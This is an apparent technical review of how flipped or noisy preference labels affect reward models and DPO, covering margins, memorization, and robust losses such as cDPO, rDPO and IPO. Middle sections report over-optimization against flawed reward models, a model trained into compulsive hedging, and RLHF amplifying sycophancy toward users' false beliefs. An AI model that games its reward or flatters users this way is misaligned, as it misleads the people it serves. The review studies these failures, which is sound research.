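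The HH-RLHF labels already contained mistakes before these flips were added. Wu estimates that 10 to 15% were wrong, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. If both groups made mistakes equally often, 63% agreement implies an error rate of about 25%. In that case, the margins halved at total error rates of about 33% and 41%.

Accuracy changed much less than the margin. For DeBERTa, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%, and it dropped to chance at 50%. Confident correct predictions became rarer, but confident wrong ones did not become more common. One would expect this pattern if flips mainly shrink margins.

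With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11% of test pairs differently than it did without flips. Accuracy dropped only slightly because the pairs it newly ranked correctly offset most of those it newly ranked incorrectly. Retraining the model with a different random seed alone might also produce some of these changes.

The scores' correlation with response length also rose, from 0.16 with no labels flipped to 0.29 with 30% flipped. At 50%, the scores were tiny but still tended to be higher for longer responses. Labels flipped half the time are unrelated to length, so this tendency must come from the network or the training process. Such tendencies affect the ranking more when averaging weakens the signal from the labels.

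### Errors on close pairs

Annotators probably make more mistakes when two responses are nearly equal in quality. Sun and colleagues model this by setting the probability of a correct label to σ(b · gap), where the gap is the difference in true reward and b measures the annotators' skill. Varying b gave overall error rates from 5% to 38%. At each error rate, they trained reward models on 40,000 simulated labels, used the models to pick the best of 500 responses, and scored the picks with a separate gold model.

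Performance fell as label errors increased, at a rate that depended on the training method. Bradley-Terry models did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. With more errors, simple classifiers held up better. They learned to predict whether a response had won its comparison, without considering the response it was compared with. Averaging over similar responses therefore does not depend on the Bradley-Terry loss.

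In this model of noise, an annotator is never wrong more than half the time, even on the closest pairs, so the average label still favors the better response. Ranking two nearly equal responses wrongly does little harm.

Wu tested a much harsher case by flipping every label on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins. Both reward models lost nearly everything they had learned, but they kept most of it when the flips were on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins instead. DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently after the small-margin flips and 23% after the large-margin flips. Flipping half of all labels at random had changed its ranking of 44%.

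Wu attributes the result to close pairs, which he says supply a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. This is true of correct labels, which have less weight in training as the margin grows. But a flipped label has more weight on an easy pair than on a close one (0.95 at a margin of 3, compared with 0.5 at a margin of 0), which suggests that flips on easy pairs should do more damage. The result held for both networks, but its cause is unclear, and it should be checked on other datasets before anyone relies on it.

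A bias that annotators share could reverse many close pairs, while random mistakes could not reverse them all. Suppose annotators value length as if it added 0.5 to a response's reward. If the shorter response is better by 3, they still choose it 92% of the time. If it is better by only 0.2, they choose the longer one 57% of the time. A bias too weak to change the majority on clear pairs can therefore reverse it on close ones, and collecting more labels would only make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order.

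Averaging can thus remove errors that are independent of each other and affect less than half of the labels on similar pairs, but not a bias that pushes most of those labels the same way. It also does not resolve contested pairs, where the margin only reflects how many people chose each response.

### Optimizing against the remaining errors

Xiao and colleagues claim that a separate reward model smooths out noisy labels. This is largely right about the first stage of RLHF, at least for independent errors. In the second stage, optimization favors high-scoring responses, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them.

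Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for a simple case. Suppose the reward model's score equals the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. Then for each point by which selection raises the score, the true reward rises on average by

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error))

If the error's variance is a quarter of the true reward's, 80% of the apparent gain is real. In this simple case, more optimization never makes the responses worse.

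Gao and colleagues found that in practice it can. They used a gold reward model as the source of truth, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimized language models against those. Scores from the smaller models kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. When selecting the best of n responses, the gold score followed

d(a − c·d)

where d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model and a and c are fitted constants. The first term represents the gain and the second the growing cost of the reward model's errors, so the gold score peaks when d = a/(2c). This decline is called over-optimization. It occurred even though the labels always matched the gold model's ranking, so label noise isn't its only cause.

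In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) added noise by flipping 25% of the labels. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. When they picked the response with the highest average score from up to 12,500 responses, over-optimization occurred with flipped labels but not with clean ones. It did not occur when they used the lowest of the five scores instead, or subtracted a penalty for disagreement among the models.

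All five models had learned from the same flipped labels, so averaging their scores could not cancel the errors they shared. But the models must have disagreed about many of the overrated responses, since the more cautious methods did help.

With reinforcement learning, these cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent over-optimization. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

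Wu ran a similar test on a smaller scale, using reward models trained on flipped labels to pick the best of up to 64 responses. A reward model trained without added flips then judged the chosen responses. The judge's score rose by 0.335 when the selecting model was also trained without added flips. This gain shrank as flips increased and vanished at 50%, although the selecting model's own scores still rose with the number of candidates. Both results at 50% are unsurprising, because labels flipped half the time contain no information, and the highest of 64 scores will nearly always exceed the highest of 8, even if the scores are random. Still, they show why a rising reward during training is not evidence that responses are improving.

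As a safeguard, Aouad and colleagues recommend limiting divergence from the starting model, with a limit that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their idealized model, this logarithm also caps the achievable gain, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the cap by only about 11%. The model assumes that labels follow the true reward apart from random noise, so the limit does not protect against a bias that annotators share.

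In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show how optimization magnifies such a bias in the case of sycophancy, here the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They prove that optimization makes a behavior more common if the behavior correlates positively with e^(r/β) among the starting model's responses.

Suppose annotators choose the agreeing response over an equally well-written correction 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. If the starting model agrees with the user 20% of the time and nothing else affects the reward, the best model agrees 40% of the time with β at 0.5 and 97% of the time with β at 0.1. A low β can therefore turn a mild preference among annotators into nearly universal behavior, even when the reward model estimates that preference correctly.

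A bias doesn't need to appear in most of the data to have this effect. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, built a dataset in which 80% of the pairs had a correct response labeled as better than an incorrect one. In the other 20%, both responses were correct, and the one labeled as better hedged with words like "possibly" while the other was confident. A confident response was never labeled as better than a hedged one for its confidence, so nothing in the data offset the reward for hedging. A language model trained against the resulting reward model at first got better at its task, then hedged more and more and got worse. Asked a riddle, it answered, "I am a casino possibly a nightclub but likely a casino." Performance also declined when only 10% of the pairs rewarded hedging.

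## How direct preference losses respond to noisy labels

Xiao and colleagues doubt that DPO averages out random mistakes as well as a reward model does, even though both are trained with the same logistic loss on the same rows. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) also warns of "catastrophic overfitting on noisy labels", and Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *ROPO* that the way DPO weights its training pairs may amplify the noise.

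The claim that DPO amplifies label noise is only interesting if the same flipped labels harm a model trained with DPO more than one trained with RLHF. A drop in DPO's performance alone is not evidence of amplification, because label noise makes every method worse.

### The ideal case

Liang and colleagues prove a theorem about what DPO learns from flipped labels if it has unlimited data and a model flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss. Let P be the share of annotators who would choose a response if nobody slipped. With a flip rate of ε below one half, DPO ends up predicting

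P_ε = P + (1 − 2P)ε

Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels moves the predicted preference probability from P towards one half by 2ε|P − ½|. At a flip rate of 16%, a 90% preference becomes 77% and a 60% preference becomes 57%, but no preference changes direction.

Liang and colleagues conclude from this that DPO is not noise-tolerant, meaning that flips change its best solution. The same is true of a reward model, since their formula is a rearrangement of ε + (1 − 2ε)P, the share that a reward model's margins settle on. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves both results and also simulates a single prompt with two responses, one of which is always better. With 20% of the labels flipped, both the reward model and DPO settled at an 80% preference for the better response, and with 40% flipped, at 60%.

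Turning scores into probabilities magnifies errors in the same way on both routes. The change in log-odds between two responses is the score gap divided by β. If β is 0.1, an error of 0.2 in the gap shifts the log-odds by 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.

A 16% flip rate shrinks a margin of 3 to 1.44, so it also reduces the change in log-odds from 30 to 14.4 at the same β. In the ideal case, flipped labels therefore leave a DPO-trained model closer to its starting point than clean labels would.

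Other theoretical work supports this. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that RLHF and DPO have the same best solution whenever the Bradley-Terry model holds. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) extends this to cases where neither the reward model nor the language model can represent the true reward. With unlimited data, the two methods still perform equally well if the reward model can represent exactly the same scores as the language model's log-ratios.

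Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, consider limited data and a much harsher kind of noise, in which an adversary inspects the dataset and relabels a fixed share of it. For linear models, they show that bad labels affect RLHF and DPO through the same quantity, the error in a logistic regression. The one difference they find is that their guarantee for RLHF needs data on the kinds of response a good model would write, while their guarantee for DPO needs data on every kind of response the model could come to favour, which is often a much stronger requirement.

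Suppose the dataset has no summaries written in verse. A few wrong labels on other summaries could happen to make verse look good, and DPO has no mechanism to account for the missing evidence. The RLHF method in this theorem does, because it scores each candidate model by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data. Ordinary RLHF doesn't take this precaution, so the theorem is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF handles wrong labels better than DPO.

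### The weight of flipped pairs

The usual argument that DPO amplifies label noise is that it weights each pair's update by σ(−margin), where the margin is positive when the model agrees with the recorded label. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* that a reasonably good model will tend to rank a mislabeled pair against its label, so these pairs get some of the strongest updates.

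Take a group of similar pairs in which the model scores the better response 3 points higher, and suppose that 16% of the labels are flipped. A correct label has a weight of σ(−3), or 0.047, and a flipped one has a weight of σ(3), or 0.953. The flipped pairs' share of the total weight is

(0.16 × 0.953) / (0.16 × 0.953 + 0.84 × 0.047) = 79%

| Margin for the better response | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a flipped label | Flipped pairs' share of the total weight |
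|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 34% |
| 1.66 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 97% |

A reward model with the same margins would give the flipped pairs exactly the same share, because its loss has the same weights. The weighting is useful as long as the pairs share features. If 16% of the labels are wrong, a margin of 3 is too large, and the heavily weighted flipped pairs bring it down to 1.66. If every pair had the same weight, the correct labels would always outweigh the flipped ones and the margin would grow for as long as training continued.

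The 79% figure is real, but it describes a correction that works the same way on both routes. The correction becomes harmful when the model can tell the mislabeled pairs apart from the rest.

### Memorizing the flips

Suppose the file contains 100 similar pairs, 84 with correct labels and 16 with flipped ones. A model that responds only to what the pairs have in common gives them all a margin of 1.66. It ranks all 100 correctly, and its average loss is 0.44.

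A model that can distinguish individual pairs can fit the file much better. It can reduce the loss to 0.007 by giving the correctly labeled pairs a margin of 5 and the flipped pairs a margin of −5, but it then ranks the 16 flipped pairs wrongly. If it ranks each new pair the way it ranks the most similar training pair, it will also get roughly 16% of new pairs wrong, while the averaging model would get none wrong. The gradient weights speed up the fitting of flipped labels because a flipped pair keeps a weight above one half until the model has reversed its ranking.

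Reward models can also memorize labels, but developers often train them for only one pass over the data, whereas two passes are common for DPO. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) trained its reward models for one pass and its DPO models for two. DPO may also memorize more easily because its score is a sum over every token in the response, which may let the model fit a label by changing the probabilities of a few distinctive words. This second explanation is a guess, and the number of passes is probably the bigger factor.

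Memorized mistakes may also have different consequences in DPO than in a reward model. A reward model that has memorized a flipped label overrates one text, which the language model may never write. DPO changes the language model directly, so fitting a flipped label requires making the better response less likely relative to the worse one, and the loss doesn't specify where the lost probability should go. Houliston and colleagues suggest that a rejected response that is already unlikely can keep losing probability throughout training, which makes other responses relatively more likely, including ones that no annotator saw.

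The training loss can reveal memorization. If two annotators agree 73% of the time, even a model that predicted the exact split among annotators on every pair would have an average loss of about 0.44 if the split were the same on every pair, or 0.37 if annotators were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. A training loss far below these values means that the model is fitting individual labels. The same check works for reward models.

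### Margins without a limit

Azar and colleagues identify a further problem when annotators are unanimous or appear to be. If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry model can match this only with an infinite score gap. The model that minimizes the loss then never writes B, whatever β is. A larger β normally keeps the model closer to its starting point, but if the score gap can grow forever, dividing it by 0.5 instead of 0.1 only delays this result.

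Few pairs have a true preference of 100%, but small samples of labels are often unanimous. Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 80%, which can easily appear as 100% in a few labels. The correct margin for this pair is 1.39. Three labels would be unanimous 52% of the time, and a single label, the usual number, always is. Nearly every row is therefore fit best by an infinite margin, unless other pairs contradict it. Among single-label rows from pairs like this one, that margin is in the wrong direction one time in five.

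The logistic scale makes this worse because it turns small differences in probability near certainty into large differences in margin. If nine of ten annotators prefer A, the ideal margin is 2.2, but if all ten do, it is infinite. A single careless click can therefore change the target from infinite to 2.2, although the two results are nearly the same evidence about which response is better.

Azar and colleagues acknowledge that all of this also applies to a reward model's loss. They argue that RLHF avoids the problem in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which leaves it underfitted and keeps its scores moderate. The second stage then weighs those scores against the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the penalty works as intended. If the score gap is 3 and β is 0.1, the change in log-odds at the optimum is 30, however long the second stage runs. DPO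 has no separate reward model, so the language model's own probabilities keep shifting as the margin grows.

This is the best theoretical argument that DPO is more fragile, but it depends on two conditions. The model must be able to fit pairs separately; otherwise, similar pairs with opposite labels keep the margin finite. Training must also continue long enough for the margins to become large. Azar and colleagues note that stopping early would also restrain DPO, so part of the protection they attribute to RLHF comes from how long people train rather than from the reward model itself.

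Their own alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

IPO loss = (margin − ½)²

IPO defines the margin as DPO does. Its loss is lowest at a margin of ½ and rises beyond it, so even a unanimous preference has a finite target. With β at 0.1, the target is a change of 5 in log-odds. If a fraction ε of labels on similar pairs is flipped, the margin settles at (1 − 2ε)/2, which is 0.34 when ε is 16%. IPO can still memorize a flipped label, but the target is then −½, a change of −5 in log-odds. A DPO model that had reached a margin of −5 on the same pair would have changed the log-odds by −50. The argument for IPO is that it limits the damage from each memorized label. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small artificial problems.

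### Scoring new responses

DPO's log-ratio can serve as a reward model, so it can be compared with a separately trained reward model on the same task. Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of model from three base models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or votes from the public site Chatbot Arena. They then measured how often each model gave the higher score to the response that annotators had preferred.

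On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the separate reward model was more accurate than DPO's score in 52% of the experiments, which is practically a tie. On pairs from other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of experiments. DPO's score was 3% less accurate on average across five kinds of shift and 7% less accurate at worst. It also did worse when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, or when only the model that wrote the responses changed.

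Lin and colleagues didn't flip any labels, but their datasets already contained mistakes. If DPO greatly amplified these mistakes, one would expect it to do worse on held-out pairs from the same dataset, and it didn't. This evidence is limited because mistakes in test labels shrink the measured differences between models. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, a real difference of 4 points in accuracy appears as 2.

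The weakness on unfamiliar pairs matters more once the model has to judge its own new responses. Lin and colleagues tested this with an iterative version of DPO, in which Gemma-2B wrote responses and then trained on a ranking of them, produced by either a separate reward model or DPO's own score. After two rounds, its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 13.9% with the separate reward model and 11.1% with DPO's own score, compared with 10.1% after a single round of ordinary DPO. It is unknown whether flipped labels would widen the gap between the two ranking methods.

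Shi and colleagues suggest why DPO's score may also need more data. A reward model only has to score finished responses, while a language model has to choose each token by how likely it is to lead to a good response. That likelihood depends on how the starting model tends to continue the text as well as on what annotators like. If annotators care about only a few things, the reward may be simple even though the token-by-token choices that lead to it are complicated.

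Their proof concerns responses of just two tokens. Each token has d features, and the reward for the first token depends on only k of them, with k much smaller than d. With n comparisons, the squared error of the reward model is then at most on the order of

(k · log d) / n

For DPO, it is at least on the order of d/n. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that 4.2% to 7.5% of features were enough for an effective reward model. With those percentages and a d of 4,096, a typical width for a language model, the two expressions differ by a factor of 1.6 to 2.9. This comparison is rough because the formulas leave out constants.

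The proof also requires fitting the reward model with a limit on the number of features it may use. Ordinary reward model training has no such limit, and searching for the best k features is hard at scale. Shi and colleagues also analyze a more practical method, but its guaranteed error shrinks only with the square root of n. The lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least about d², and with that much data the practical method's guarantee is no better than DPO's. The theorem therefore shows that a gap can exist under a strong sparsity assumption, but not that normal training would produce one.

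In a small experiment that supports this idea, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons about safety or overall quality. As the amount of data fell, the separate reward model increasingly outperformed DPO in accuracy. If this holds for larger models, label noise would indirectly hurt DPO more, because a set of noisy labels is only as informative as a smaller set of clean ones, and DPO needs more data.

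Shi and colleagues also prove that DPO does better than RLHF if the reward model is too weak to represent what annotators want but the language model is strong enough. When they froze most of the reward model's layers in an experiment, an online form of DPO beat RLHF. They think a weak reward model may explain why DPO did so well against PPO in the original experiments by Rafailov and colleagues.

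### Training DPO on flipped labels

The most systematic experiment is in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. The researchers first trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a conversation. T5-Large, a much smaller language model, wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. The reward model's scores determined the correct label for each pair, so the researchers knew the exact flip rate.

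They then added noise in three ways: flipping labels at random, drawing each label from Bradley-Terry probabilities (which puts most of the mistakes on close pairs), and adding a random error to each response's score before comparing. After DPO training with β at 0.5, they measured how often the large reward model scored the new model's responses higher than the starting model's.

Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, each additional 10 points lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of the comparisons at 45% noise, but fewer than half at 50%, when labels contained no information. At a given noise rate, the three kinds of noise were about equally harmful.

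Liang and colleagues cite this work for the statement that 10% more noise can reduce DPO's win rate by 30%. That is accurate only at the noise levels where the win rate falls most steeply. Agreement of 65% to 77% implies flip rates of about 13% to 23%, a range in which the win rate fell only mildly.

The curve has the shape one would expect if DPO averages over similar pairs. With 30% of labels flipped, the majority label among 25 similar pairs is wrong about 2% of the time. This rises to about 15% with 40% flipped, 31% with 45%, and 50% with half. Noise therefore has little effect at first, but the method fails quickly as the share of flipped labels approaches half. Reward models in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* also performed fairly well until 30 to 40% of the labels were flipped.

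Strengthening the penalty for leaving the starting model did not protect DPO from noise, and sometimes made the results worse. This fits the argument by Azar and colleagues that β, which sets the penalty's strength, becomes ineffective. A simpler explanation is that a stronger penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones. Increasing dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, clearly hurt performance. The experiment had no reward-model arm, so it shows how sensitive DPO is to noise but not whether RLHF would have been less sensitive.

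Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, explain the mild part of the curve mathematically. Their theorem covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related loss that stops pushing once the margin reaches a set value. They imagine two kinds of prompt, each calling for a different one-token answer. Inside the model, each kind forms a cluster around its own direction. A number γ measures how tightly the clusters are packed and N is the number of training examples. If the two directions are far enough apart, the test error is at most on the order of

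e^(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

where d is again the number of features. With d at 4,096 and γ at 0.25, the exponent is about −23, so the error is practically zero. The flip rate doesn't appear in this bound. It matters only through a condition that ε must stay below one half by a certain distance, which shrinks roughly as √(log N / N). If the clusters are looser, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as

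1 / (γ²(1 − 2ε)²)

This contains the same factor of 1/κ that determines how many noisy labels are needed to replace one clean label. Raising the flip rate from 16% to 40% multiplies that factor by nearly 12.

The theorem applies to the early part of training, before the loss has fallen far. At the start, every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. The flipped labels then cancel an equal number of correct ones, so the update keeps the right direction but is scaled by 1 − 2ε. The flipped pairs have not yet gained extra weight, and the model has had no time to memorize them. Im and Li regard this restriction to early training as realistic because developers usually stop fine-tuning before the loss gets near its minimum, but the theorem doesn't rule out amplification in longer runs.

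They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements that a model with a certain trait would or would not agree with, flipping from 0% to 50% of the labels in steps of five points. One trait was a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other was a willingness to make "acausal trades", a form of cooperation without communication. The model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement were more than three times as far apart for acausal trades as for removing safety precautions. Accuracy on the safety trait began to decline steadily at a much lower flip rate than accuracy on acausal trades. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B separated the statements less well and was less robust to flipped labels.

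The pattern was similar for all three losses. DPO did not do noticeably worse than IPO, as it should have if unlimited margins were the main source of harm, so such margins were probably not important in these two-pass runs. But Im and Li measured only how well the models ranked two one-token answers, which is much easier than writing a good response.

### A study that found no overfitting

Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, reported that DPO did not overfit, which would be evidence against amplification. They trained Zephyr-7B on a dataset with both human and GPT-4-Turbo preferences and scored the results on MT-Bench, where a GPT-4 model marks answers out of ten. The table shows the scores after they flipped various shares of the labels. Before DPO training, the model scored 6.753.

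| Labels flipped | Trained on human preferences | Trained on GPT-4-Turbo preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.722 | 6.994 |
| 5% | 6.759 | 6.956 |
| 25% | 6.731 | 7.013 |
| 50% | 6.703 | 7.081 |
| 75% | 6.584 | 6.984 |

The MT-Bench scores hardly changed even when 75% of the labels were flipped, so that most of them marked the worse response as better. No method that was learning from the labels could be robust to that. Training on the human preferences had not improved the MT-Bench score to begin with, so there was no gain for noise to reduce. This test therefore can't distinguish a model that resists bad labels from one whose score barely depends on its labels.

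The detailed results also contradict the headline. Devanathan and colleagues concluded that DPO did overfit the human preferences at the default β of 0.1, and that lowering β to 0.00625 fixed it. The MT-Bench scores are a poor basis for either conclusion, since the supposed overfitting was a fall from 6.744 to 6.722. The training loss is more informative. It dropped to 0.031, so the model gave the recorded labels an average probability of about 97%. If people disagreed about these pairs as often as they do in most datasets, a model could reach this only by memorizing labels. With the lower β, the loss ended at 0.219 and the MT-Bench score at 7.184, the highest in the study.

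With the default β, IPO's score on human preferences fell to 5.484, well below the starting model's. Tuning raised it to 7.113, still slightly below tuned DPO. Limiting the margin evidently doesn't prevent a badly tuned model from getting worse.

Memorization is not always harmful. Devanathan and colleagues mention that the developers of Zephyr-7B saw signs of overfitting during the first pass of DPO training, yet the model kept improving on later passes. A training loss below the floor set by annotator disagreement is a reason to check the model's responses, but it does not prove that they have become worse.

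Several papers that propose new losses also tested plain DPO and generally found it fragile under label noise. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), plain DPO's win rate against a DPO model trained on clean labels fell from 45.9% when 10% of labels were flipped to 34.5% when 30% were. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that DPO and a related loss, SimPO, were the most sensitive of the methods tested. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) reports that DPO's performance dropped significantly at high noise rates. These papers mostly compare DPO with other direct losses, so they do not show how a reward model would have performed.

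### Both routes on the same flipped labels

Wang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They trained reward models and DPO models on the same two datasets, from the same two base models, with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-5 then judged how often each method's responses beat the starting model's. The win rates for plain reward models and plain DPO were as follows.

| Base model and dataset | Method | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | Total drop |
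|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF | Reward model | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% | 10.3 |
| | DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Reddit summaries | Reward model | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% | 10.3 |
| | DPO | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% | 16.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH-RLHF | Reward model | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% | 19.5 |
| | DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% | 17.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, Reddit summaries | Reward model | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% | 18.0 |
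| | DPO | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% | 19.4 |

DPO's win rate fell more than the reward model's in three of the four comparisons. The average drop was 17.1 points for DPO and 14.5 for the reward model. The whole difference arose between 0% and 20% flipped labels, where DPO lost 7.1 points and the reward model 4.4. From 20% to 40%, each lost about 10. If DPO amplified noise in general, one would expect the gap to widen as more labels were flipped. The tables list no margins of error, so differences of this size could also be partly chance.

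Wang and colleagues' test doesn't compare DPO and the reward-model approach on equal terms, because they trained no language model against the reward model. They used it only to pick the best of 20 responses from the starting model. This limits divergence from the starting model to about 2, less than in any of the three RLHF runs by Stiennon and colleagues, whereas a DPO model can move much further. Best-of-20 selection also avoids most of the over-optimization that Coste and colleagues saw with flipped labels. If Wang and colleagues had trained a language model against the reward model, it might have lost as much as DPO did, or more.

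A fair test would train a finished language model by each route, using the same flipped labels, starting model and number of passes through the data. It would compare the two models at equal divergence from the starting model, with their responses judged without reference to the noisy labels. None of the experiments above does all of this, so nobody can yet reliably estimate the difference.

The DPO loss does not itself amplify label noise. Random flips shift its ideal solution exactly as they shift a reward model's, and both methods give the flipped pairs heavy weight. Amplification is more plausible in long DPO runs on small or varied datasets, where few similar pairs contradict a wrong label, the model has time to memorize it, and no separate stage keeps the margins moderate. At the flip rates that ordinary annotator disagreement implies, DPO still learns most of what the labels contain,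 and skipping the reward model seems to lower the win rate by a few additional points at most.

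## Loss functions that correct for wrong labels

In long DPO runs, a model can fit individual wrong labels. Changing the loss is the cheapest way to prevent this because it needs no new annotations. The change requires an assumption about how labels go wrong, and the methods differ mainly in that assumption.

### A known flip rate, the same for every pair

The simplest assumption is that every label is wrong with the same known probability ε. Write L(w, l) for the DPO loss on the recorded label and L(l, w) for the loss on its reverse. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two:

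cDPO loss = (1 − ε) L(w, l) + ε L(l, w)

Robust DPO (rDPO), the method of *Provably Robust DPO*, subtracts the reversed loss and rescales the result:

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. The cDPO loss does not.

Suppose the file records that beach summary A beat B, the model's margin for A is 1, and ε is 0.2. The DPO loss is 0.31 on the recorded label and 1.31 on its reverse. The cDPO loss is then 0.8 × 0.31 + 0.2 × 1.31 = 0.51, and the rDPO loss is (0.8 × 0.31 − 0.2 × 1.31) / 0.6, or about −0.02. Training depends on the gradient weights. cDPO subtracts ε from the DPO weight σ(−margin), and rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to it, which is ⅓ here.

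| Margin for the recorded choice | DPO weight | cDPO weight | rDPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |

With ε = 0.2, the cDPO weight reaches zero at a margin of ln((1 − ε)/ε), or 1.39, and is negative beyond it, so no single label can push a margin past that point. This protects against memorization but doesn't undo the effect of flipped labels. If 20% of the labels are flipped in a group of similar pairs on which everyone would agree, plain DPO settles at a margin of 1.39 and cDPO at only 0.75, because the cDPO loss applies a further 20% flip rate to labels that already include flips.

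With rDPO, the average pull from the correct and flipped labels in this group is σ(−margin), the same as with clean labels. This depends on the pairs sharing features. If the model can distinguish one pair from the rest, the rDPO loss on that pair has no lower limit, so memorizing a wrong label reduces the loss more than it would under plain DPO.

The rDPO correction becomes unstable as ε approaches one half, because it divides by 1 − 2ε. At a flip rate of 45%, it adds 4.5 to the weight of every label, correct or flipped. These additions nearly cancel over a large dataset but not within a batch. In a batch of 16 similar pairs, chance variation in the number of flips typically changes the average pull by about 1.2, while the pull the model should follow is at most 0.5 once it ranks the pairs correctly. At a flip rate of 20%, the chance variation is only 0.17. The error bound in *Provably Robust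 DPO* implies that the number of labels needed grows by the usual factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20% and 100 at 45%.

Overestimating the flip rate is also risky. If someone set ε to a disagreement rate of 27% instead of the 16% flip rate it implies, rDPO would treat a true preference of 80% as 94%, and give an infinite margin to any true preference above about 84%.

Test results conflict on which correction is better. *Provably Robust DPO* trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of them with flipped labels, and scored the reviews with a sentiment model. rDPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels, while DPO scored 0.88 and cDPO 0.83 with the flipped labels. On unaltered HH-RLHF data with ε set to 0.1, rDPO raised Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO.

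*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) compared methods directly with DPO at flip rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. On Reddit summaries, rDPO's wins over DPO exceeded its losses by 33, 41 and 41 percentage points, while cDPO's losses exceeded its wins by 22, 24 and 15. Assuming uniform flips apparently helps less when the flips depend on features of the responses, as they did in *When Human Preferences Flip*. In that study, rDPO won 55% of comparisons with the starting model at a 20% flip rate, against 56% for DPO and 66% for cDPO.

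The same corrections work for reward models. In the film-review test, a model trained with PPO scored 0.78 when its reward model used the ordinary loss and 0.94 when it used an rDPO-style loss. Plain PPO did worse than plain DPO on the same flipped labels, the opposite of what we would expect if DPO amplified noise. This is weak evidence because it comes from one easy task and the two methods had different training schedules.

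### Losses that limit margins or weights

IPO, the squared loss that Azar and colleagues proposed, needs no estimate of the flip rate ε. Random flips shrink all its margins by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, so a developer who knows ε can undo the effect by raising the target margin. No single rescaling would undo the effect under the logistic loss.

However, IPO limits only the target, not the strength of the pull towards it. A label that the model contradicts by a margin of 3 pulls seven times as hard as it did at the start of training. IPO did worse than plain DPO in the film-review test (0.82 against 0.88) and at all three flip rates in both of Qu and colleagues' tasks. Devanathan and colleagues found that IPO's results vary greatly with tuning, so these comparisons don't rule it out, but they give little reason to choose it as a remedy.

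Liang and colleagues' ROPO adds a bounded term to the DPO loss. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives the combined loss as

α σ(−margin) + γ (−log σ(margin))

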